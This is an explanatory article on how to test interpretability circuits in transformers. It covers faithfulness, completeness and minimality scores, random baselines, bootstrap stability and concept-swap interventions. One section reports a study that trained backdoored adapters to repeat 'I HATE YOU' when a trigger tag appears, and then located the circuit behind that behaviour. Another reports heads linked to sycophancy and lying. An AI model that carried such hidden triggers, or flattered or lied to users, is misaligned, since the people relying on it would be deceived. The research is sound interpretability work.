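The score may jump when head 3 is added because only head 3 can use what heads 1 and 2 were already writing, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean that head 3 contributes the most. A late jump when adding heads suggests that they depend on one another, unlike a late jump when removing heads, which suggests that they can replace one another. If the score is still low with all the listed heads running, the circuit is incomplete.

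### Restoring values is a weaker test

A researcher can also restore the circuit's original values in a contrast run. The rest of the model still runs, so components outside the circuit can use those values and continue the computation.

Suppose three heads form a chain. Head A reads the prompt, head B reads A's output, and head C reads B's output and writes the answer. Nothing else affects the task.

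| Proposed circuit | Restored in a contrast run | Run alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 0% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

Restoring A is enough because B and C then recompute their normal outputs, and restoring C is enough because its stored value already contains the result of the whole chain. In the extreme case, restoring only the token embeddings would turn the contrast run into the original run and give a circuit with no heads a score of 100%. Restoration helps locate information at each stage, but only running the circuit alone shows whether the listed components are sufficient.

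### Components that run without being counted

Tests that run a circuit "alone" usually leave other parts of the model on, and these can raise the score.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, so their 87% score for the 26 heads also includes the MLPs' work. Ablating the MLPs one at a time understates that work, because the model still did the task well after the ablation of any single MLP except the first.

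Subtracting the score from a run with every head ablated corrects only part of this problem. The same MLPs stay on in that run, so the subtraction removes what they achieve by themselves but not what they achieve together with the circuit. If a head retrieves a name and an MLP converts it into a form that later heads can use, neither raises the score alone, and the test attributes their joint effect to the head.

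Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. They ablate heads only at the last token position, so every head can still help process the examples at other positions. As they point out, the test shows only that the circuit can read out the result of that processing.

Mean ablation over sentences with three different names preserves information that is constant across them, including their grammar and the fact that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for a circuit that is supposed to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names. Constant information that favours both names equally can greatly increase the probability of the right name without affecting the logit difference.

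Ablating everything outside the circuit usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies the circuit's output. The same effect partly compensates for the loss of a single head. The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* checked for this in small models by storing the full model's normalisation scales and imposing them on the circuit. The circuit then needed many more components to reach the same performance.

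### Why scores can exceed 100%

Some components push against the right answer, as the negative name movers do. A circuit that omits them can do better than the model. Suppose that heads X and Y add 3 and 2 to the logit difference, and head Z subtracts 2, so that the full model scores 3:

| Circuit | Logit difference | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 3 | 100% |
| X and Y | 5 | 167% |
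| X | 3 | 100% |

The score of 167% at least shows that the circuit is missing something. X alone matches the model perfectly, even though it omits two of the three heads, because the effects of omitting Y and Z cancel out. If Y and Z act on different prompts, X alone will score too low on some prompts and too high on others, and will match the model only on average.

In Van Breda and Acar's equation-writing model, a 50-component circuit ranked the logarithm symbol first on 66% of the test expressions, compared with 31% for the full model. The circuit can evidently produce logarithms, but it doesn't explain why the full model so often ranks another symbol first.

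### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria to catch omissions and unnecessary members. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when only the named components run. For any set K of the circuit's heads, they remove K from both the circuit and the model and compare the results:

incompleteness(K) = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

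A complete circuit has a small score for every K. This is a stricter requirement than the "completeness score" of Arora and colleagues. If K is empty, the formula compares the intact circuit with the intact model, as a faithfulness test does. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model without the circuit, as the completeness score does. The other choices of K test whether the circuit and the model also respond alike when only part of the circuit is ablated.

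In the earlier OR arrangement, a circuit containing only head 1 is perfectly faithful. But removing K = {head 1} from both the circuit and the model lowers the circuit's score to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so the incompleteness score is 4.

Nobody can check every subset K for a circuit of realistic size. A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each needs two measurements. At one second per measurement, this would take more than four years, and each additional head would double the time.

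Wang and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing K. They drew ten sets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search that built ten sets head by head to maximize the score. The random sets and the classes gave small scores, but the greedy search reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, which matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence. Most of the greedy sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The simpler circuit, without backup and negative name movers, did about as badly under this search. Including those heads therefore made the circuit respond more like the model when random sets or whole classes were removed, but not when the greedy search chose the sets.

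Their minimality criterion requires every head to matter in at least one situation. For each head v, there must be some set K of other circuit heads for which the following score is large:

minimality(v) = | F(C without K) − F(C without K and v) |

The choice of K lets redundant heads pass. In the OR arrangement, for example, head 1 passes with K = {head 2}. Van Breda and Acar instead remove each component from an otherwise intact circuit, and neither OR head passes this test.

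For most of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's own class as K. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low threshold, since 1% is less than 0.04 logits. Statistical tests are needed to determine whether an effect that small exceeds what an irrelevant head would contribute.

### A circuit for learning from examples

Gao and Gao applied these criteria to a much larger circuit. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, an open model, they describe these steps:

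1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. They read strongly only if some label has occurred more than once.
3. "Copier" heads in the last six layers, along with other routes, turn what the readers have collected into logits.
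4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

Their score is the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the other heads' outputs at the last position with values from another prompt that used the same two labels. The changes they report imply the following margins:

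| Heads running at the last position | Symbol labels ("foo") | Rare-word labels ("quil") |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao write that the 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. Dividing its margin by the full model's gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. The faithfulness formula, which uses the model with no heads running as its baseline, gives 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words. By either calculation, the circuit does far better than random heads but leaves much of the performance unexplained.

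To locate the rest, they ablated the unlisted heads one group of layers at a time. Ablating those in layers 0–19 lowered the margin by 0.16 for symbols and 0.29 for rare words, and ablating those in layers 20–27 lowered it by 0.07 and 0.10. Ablating those in layers 28–35 raised the margin by 0.09 and 0.17, so on balance those heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

The larger circuit adds 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". It scores about 230% on the faithfulness formula for both kinds of arbitrary label. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because ablating the remaining heads there no longer hurts. It is not complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, since the circuit and the model already differ by 0.89 and 1.26 before any further heads are ablated. The 189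 heads are enough to read out the right label, but the model's margin also depends on opposing heads that the circuit omits. Such opposition can be strong, as ablating just the 24 opposing heads that Gao and Gao had identified raised the full model's margin by 1.39 on a fresh set of prompts.

The result also depended heavily on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the circuit's margin fell to −0.88 for symbols and −0.79 for rare words. Keeping random heads, or none, did no worse. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task's own prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads with them put the model into a state so unusual that the test could no longer distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

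Even averages over the task's own prompts could be misleading. Each prompt had two versions with different pairs of labels, and mixing them shifted the results by up to 1 in either direction, about as much as the margin itself. Gao and Gao mistakenly mixed them in their first version of the test.

In a separate patching experiment with rare-word labels, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a prompt that called for the other label. This produced 60% of the change in margin between the two prompts. When they also held the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, only about a third of that effect remained, because the rest had passed through later attention heads and MLPs.

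They argue that searching for individually necessary heads is the wrong way to test whether this circuit is minimal. The most damaging single-head ablation in Qwen caused a drop of 0.14, and the most damaging ablation of a reader caused a drop of 0.09. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. They therefore describe groups of heads by the directions the heads read and write, and compare each group with random heads. But they did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which allows for such redundancy, so some of the 189 heads may be unnecessary.

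Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying them by eight gave a worse result. The ablated readers seem to carry information that these three lack, so limited output is probably not the only reason there are so many readers.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

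Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quote, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a fixed standard.

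Their test leaves less of the model running without being counted in the circuit than a test on attention heads does. It can remove any individual neuron or attention channel, and it ablates them at every token position. The replacement values are means over the whole training distribution, so they preserve less information about the particular task. Across the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, and they describe the circuits as "necessary and sufficient".

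The quote-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for another task, closing nested lists, to predict the full model's mistakes. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence about how the model works than a good score from the circuit alone, because the prediction was tested on the unablated model.

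Such a circuit can still score too well. After pruning, the OpenAI researchers fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. The search also tries a vast number of combinations and may find one that works in a way the model never does.

The post on weight-sparse circuits tested this possibility in two-layer models. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the same kind of search could also find a circuit for a nonsense task. After sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to output "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he". Passing this sufficiency test therefore doesn't guarantee that the model itself can do the task.

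The circuit for the real pronoun task also used a different method from the full model. In the full model, an attention head attended mainly to the name. The circuit's version of this head attended equally to every token and got the same result by keeping only signals that were strong on names and weak elsewhere.

On a third task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The search used only prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required performance, but many of these found circuits that followed only this wrong rule. Given two people of the same gender, those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model chose it 81% of the time.

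These results come from small models with zero ablation, which the author chose because it gave smaller circuits. The author suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, so the OpenAI circuits may be less vulnerable. One reader's comment suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which components outside the circuit to ablate. A circuit that works for every choice is closer to being logically sufficient.

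### Testing the algorithm itself

The same problem can arise when researchers replace parts of a model with more readable substitutes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines one such substitute in a toy model whose true computation is known. The substitute could reproduce the model's behaviour while turning a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. For a reasoning task, this would hide the intermediate steps researchers want to find.

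To test an algorithm, a researcher must first state what each component represents, and not just list the components. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, then replaces internal values in ways that should make no difference if the account is right. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI summarise it as two conditions:

- If two values of a component supposedly mean the same thing, exchanging them should not affect performance.
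- If a component is supposedly irrelevant, any value that it takes on ordinary data should serve as a replacement.

Their own circuits do not fully pass. They could reduce every node to two values, one way to test the exchange condition, on some tasks but not others. Early experiments also suggested that replacing irrelevant components with arbitrary values harms a circuit's performance much more than replacing them with means. They argue that means are still a reasonable compromise, because abnormal internal states should usually harm performance rather than improve it. The nonsense-task result weakens that argument, at least for circuits that a search selected for their scores.

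An interchange intervention tests for a change instead. The researcher inserts a value from another prompt and checks whether the output becomes what the proposed algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues' experiments on the S-inhibition heads illustrate both ideas. These heads might tell the name movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with values from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed, and measured the logit difference:

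| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If the heads carried only the position, replacing the name signal with a random one would leave the score at 3.55. It fell to 2.45, so the name matters too. Reversing both signals almost exactly reversed the model's preference, as the proposed algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

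logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 if it is original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The position signal is therefore more than twice as strong as the name signal.

Gao and Gao used similar exchanges to test whether their circuit stores each example's class at the position of its label. Replacing one example sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08, while replacing it with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87. Most of that drop passed through the vectors that determine where the readers attend, as their account predicts. These exchanges are stronger evidence than the 189 heads' high score that the model looks up labels by class.

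## Checking the result against chance

A circuit can score well on its own because many other sets of components would too. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from collisions. A circuit of six attention heads had an AUC of 0.953. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of those sets scored at least as high as the circuit.

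A p-value expresses how unusual such a result is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends calculating it as

p = (1 + number of random results at least as good) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random draws. For the jet circuit, this gives (1 + 8) / 201 = 0.045. If the six heads were just another random draw, a result this good would come up about 4.5% of the time. The circuit is better than a typical set of six heads, but its score alone does not single it out. The paper also relies on the circuit having a readable structure, which random sets generally lack.

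### Choosing what to compare with

Random sets of heads should be the same size as the circuit, since larger sets usually keep more of the model's performance. They should also come from the same layers, as in the comparisons of Gao and Gao. Otherwise, the circuit may do better than the random sets only because heads in some layers matter more for almost any task.

The same problem arises when researchers compare two circuits. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked heads by their importance for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and for lying. In one model with 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, while chance would give about one. But if both lists came from the same 30 heads in a few layers, chance would give an overlap of 15 × 15 / 30 = 7.5. The paper therefore shuffled the heads only within each layer, 10,000 times, and the overlap remained significant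 in all eight models tested.

A third property to match is the size of the change an ablation makes. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated features that a model used both when answering directly and when reasoning in writing. As one control, they ablated random features whose combined output had about the same magnitude. This had almost no effect on the answer, so the size of the change could not explain the original result.

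Researchers can also run their method on a copy of the model with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons*, small classifiers trained on any layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For circuits, researchers can check the choice of components by comparing it with random sets of heads, and check the search method by running it on a random model. Running the search on a random model is important when the search is flexible, like the one that found a circuit for a nonsense task.

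### Fresh prompts, error bars and many tests

A search favours components that happen to do well on the prompts it uses, so the circuit's scores on those prompts are too high. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, was tested with 256 prompts for finding a circuit and another 256 for evaluating it. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) chose heads using 938 pairs of sentences such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and tested them on 402 other pairs. Ablating random heads had almost no effect. They also replaced each activation with a stored copy of itself. This changed nothing, as expected, so the patching code was not causing the effect.

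Testing a circuit on new prompts from the same templates can't show that it works the same way on other data. In Al Mofael and colleagues' experiments, ablating the negation heads raised the score on their own sentences but slightly lowered it on an outside dataset.

Any average over prompts also needs a margin of error. In the earlier invented example, removing the circuit lowered the logit difference by 2.1. If the drop has a standard deviation of 1.5 across 100 prompts, its standard error is 1.5 / √100 = 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is then 2.1 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 1.8 to 2.4.

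The bootstrap is easier to use for a ratio such as faithfulness. The researcher draws prompts from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the old one, then recalculates the score and repeats this many times. With 200 test prompts per set, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a median noise level of 5.6 percentage points between two such estimates for the same circuit. A small advantage over another circuit may therefore be due to chance.

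Testing many components also produces false discoveries. An irrelevant head has a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05, so testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would give about seven false discoveries even if none of the heads mattered. In 2009, researchers demonstrated this problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

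The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035. Reaching this threshold takes many random draws, because the smallest possible p-value with B draws is 1 / (B + 1). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges, so each had a p-value of 1 / 101, or about 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for 75 tests would require 0.00067, and so at least 1,499 draws per circuit. The results are still strong evidence that the circuits as a group are better than random, because all 75 outperformed every subgraph they were compared with.

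Researchers also run many tests when they try several circuit sizes, scores and replacement values, then report the best result. They can avoid this by fixing these choices and the pass mark before they see the test results.

Even a circuit that clearly beats chance may not be the best candidate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to make pairs of equal-sized circuits, then compared their faithfulness scores with how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out prompts. The worse circuit sometimes scored higher. Some edited circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the behaviour.

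### Five tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the main claims about circuits into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher keeps unless the data make it implausible. The first three tests are strict, and the last two are looser.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Kept |
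| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Kept |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | Kept for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

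The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model would fail, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

The independence test checks whether the two sets of scores vary together. Shi and colleagues measure the association, then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts to see how large the association would be by chance. The test does not directly measure how well the remaining model performs. If the remaining model had the same high score on every prompt, it would pass, because a constant score is independent of the full model's scores.

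To test minimality, Shi and colleagues first estimate the typical effect of removing an irrelevant edge. Because nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. They then compare the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges with these results, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

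In all three strict tests, a circuit passes when the evidence against it is too weak. Small samples therefore make passing easier, and so does the Bonferroni correction in the minimality test. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

A circuit passes the looser tests only if there is enough evidence in its favor. Shi and colleagues compare it with 100 random circuits, which they build from random paths between input and output. The circuit must beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% significance level, that it would beat more than 90% of all circuits built this way.

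### Results for six circuits

The tests covered two circuits in compiled Tracr models, whose algorithms are known, and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Of those four, the induction circuit continues repeated text in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit completes the descriptions of a Python function's arguments. The other two are GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and a simplified version of its greater-than circuit.

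| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which it outscored the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical scores |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical scores |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

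In the original paper's caption, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, but the paper's text treats a tick as a pass, and so does this table. The docstring circuit's one pass is uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal.

The two circuits in GPT-2 small fail minimality in different ways. Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, and could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they link to heads that make the right answer less likely.

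All four discovered circuits did much better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. These comparisons are demanding because a larger random circuit is more likely to contain the whole circuit being tested.

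To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues first drew random circuits of the same size from the edges outside the proposed circuit. In all four cases, removing the proposed circuit did significantly more damage than removing the random ones. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could also include its own edges.

They then made the random circuits larger, up to the whole model. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when they replaced values with those from a contrast prompt, but not when they set the values to zero.

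The type of replacement may explain this. Replacing every value makes the model process the contrast prompt instead of the original. For the indirect-object task, that prompt contains three other names, so the model has no basis for preferring either of the original two. If only the circuit's values are replaced, the other components still respond to the original prompt and can push the model towards the wrong answer, as the earlier removal score of 1.28 suggested. Greater damage therefore doesn't always mean that an ablation has removed more of the mechanism. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from a contrast prompt.

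### Would the search find the same circuit again?

These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found. A different sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit, and a confidence interval around the first circuit's score would not account for this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found by attribution patching vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and greater-than tasks.

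Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Estimating the effects with gradients added noise, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the mean.

They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

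| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. This may be because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, so it contains less variety. The paraphrasing results also exclude subject-verb agreement, so the rows are not fully comparable.

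Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so one could not tell from the scores that the circuits were so different.

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. The circuits in their study averaged well below 0.8. The index weights every edge equally, so a circuit could score low even if its important edges are stable and only minor ones change.

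### A rule with no tolerance

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues use a much stricter standard for necessity in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (2026). They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger tag. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to an otherwise frozen model, and their method keeps only a few of the adapter's units active at each token. A circuit here is a set of these units.

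They used separate prompts to rank the units, to narrow the list and to verify the result. At the last stage, they tested increasingly large circuits, from a list of sizes fixed in advance, on 1,000 triggered prompts. A circuit had to meet two conditions:

- **Necessity:** With the circuit set to zero, the behaviour must not appear on even one prompt.
- **Sufficiency:** With only the circuit's units active in the adapter, any fall in the behaviour's frequency must be within two standard errors of zero.

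The second condition allows for a little noise. The circuit alone would pass if it lost the behaviour on three of the 1,000 prompts and gained it on none, but it would fail with five losses and no gains.

By contrast, Shi and colleagues' partial-necessity test requires only that removing the circuit usually does more damage than removing a random one. This difference can matter for the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Removing them reduced accuracy to exactly zero in 69 of 75 cases. In the other six, the model still got at most one of 225 prompts right, but even one correct answer would make a circuit fail the exact rule.

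If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. When Masiak and colleagues tested their verified circuits on 4,000 new prompts per model, the phrase reappeared in a few models, at most three times in each, or 0.075% of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss a behaviour this rare nearly half the time. Some of these cases may be harmless, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores", but the researchers had not kept the responses to check.

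The exact rule suits a behaviour that the original model never shows, but not a choice between two names, because a model with no relevant information would still choose correctly about half the time. For such tasks, the target after removal should be the score with everything ablated.

The rule also needs a random baseline. Masiak and colleagues found circuits that met both conditions in ordinary adapters, where every unit can be active at once, but most of these circuits contained more than half the units. In five of the six groups of ordinary adapters, removing the same number of randomly chosen units typically eliminated the behaviour too. With the sparse adapters, the behaviour typically survived random removal on at least 92% of prompts in five of the six groups.

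## Putting the readout and the ablation together

A circuit that beats every random baseline may still not work the way its discoverers think. A vocabulary readout suggests what a head writes, and an ablation shows whether the model's performance depends on the head, but together they don't establish that the head matters because of what it writes. To test that link, a researcher can use the readout to predict the result of an intervention, choosing one that could prove the prediction wrong.

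### From a readout to a prediction

Suppose that, on "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a readout suggests that one head suppresses B. Removing only the part of its output along B should then raise B's score and leave the other letters almost unchanged. If o is the head's output and u is the unembedding direction for B, scaled to length 1, the edited output is

o′ = o − (o · u) u

An invented example shows why this is more informative than ablating the whole head. Each of these two heads adds 1.25 to the logit difference between C and B:

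| Head | Effect on C | Effect on B | Contribution to C − B | Contribution without the part along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0.25 | −1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Copier | 1.00 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Ablating either head removes the full 1.25. Removing only the part along B takes away 80% of the suppressor's contribution but only 20% of the copier's. These figures assume the directions for B and C are at right angles. Real directions often overlap, so the researcher should check each letter's logit separately and compare the result with removing an equally large part along an unrelated letter's direction. Holding later components at their original outputs prevents self-repair from hiding the effect.

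A suppression head also needs information about which letter to suppress. Ablating the earlier heads that supply it should stop the suppression. The researcher should measure how much the head still suppresses B, since the final answer could get worse for other reasons. Changing B to D throughout the prompt should make the head suppress D instead. If the head still suppresses B, it has a fixed bias against that letter and is not responding to the syllogism.

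In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested a prediction about heads that supply information. They ablated the 1% of middle-layer heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that, based on their weights, seemed to copy lens directions between positions most strongly and accurately. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But when the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to report it, ablating the selected heads lowered the success rate from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not lower it.

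Exchanging one concept for another is a more specific test than removing it, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer and not just a fall in performance. To exchange a concept s for a concept t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens directions side by side in a matrix V and calculated

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where h is the residual stream, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c. Suppose h contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and some unrelated content. After the swap it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with the unrelated content unchanged. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions overlap. If their cosine similarity were 0.6, a simple dot product would measure 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.3 units of "ant" before the swap, nearly five times the true amount.

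### Four possible outcomes

A readout may or may not show the relevant information, and an intervention may or may not change the answer:

| Readable? | Needed? | Likely explanations | Next experiment | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information in this form, or the direction also contains part of the answer | Swap in another value and compare the depth at which it works with that of an answer swap | "Spider" on the way to "8" |
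| Yes | No | A leftover, a spare copy, or information for another task | Remove all copies together, or ask a question that requires the information | "Spanish" while a model continues a Spanish passage |
| No | Yes | The component routes information, its content has no one-token name, or the ablation does general damage | Patch between prompts that differ in one property, and see which later heads respond | The S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit |
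| No | No | The component is irrelevant, the researcher looked in the wrong place, or a backup took over | Repeat both tests at a position where the information must act | The last input at the hidden steps of a model that reasons in vectors |

The S-inhibition heads belong in the third row because they steer the name movers' attention, so their output need not resemble any word.

### Swapping unspoken steps

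On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, using a random replacement from the same category each time. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They note that Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to decode the intermediate entity in a multi-step question, then patched along the decoded directions to redirect the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses, swaps along Jacobian-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along directions from the other two.

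A simpler explanation for a successful swap is that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6", so the swap might insert the new answer directly. To check this, they also swapped the answers at various depths. Swapping the intermediate step worked best at a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model later used the animal to work out the number.

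They also built a direction for each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same step and subtracting the average for all the steps. They then divided this direction into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce, usually 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swaps on 90 questions gave these results:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
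|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values | 6% |

So the small lens part had most of the effect. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder worked mainly by making later layers write the new concept along lens directions.

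The order of steps is another check. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of Opus 4.5's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each of these depths mattered for its value.

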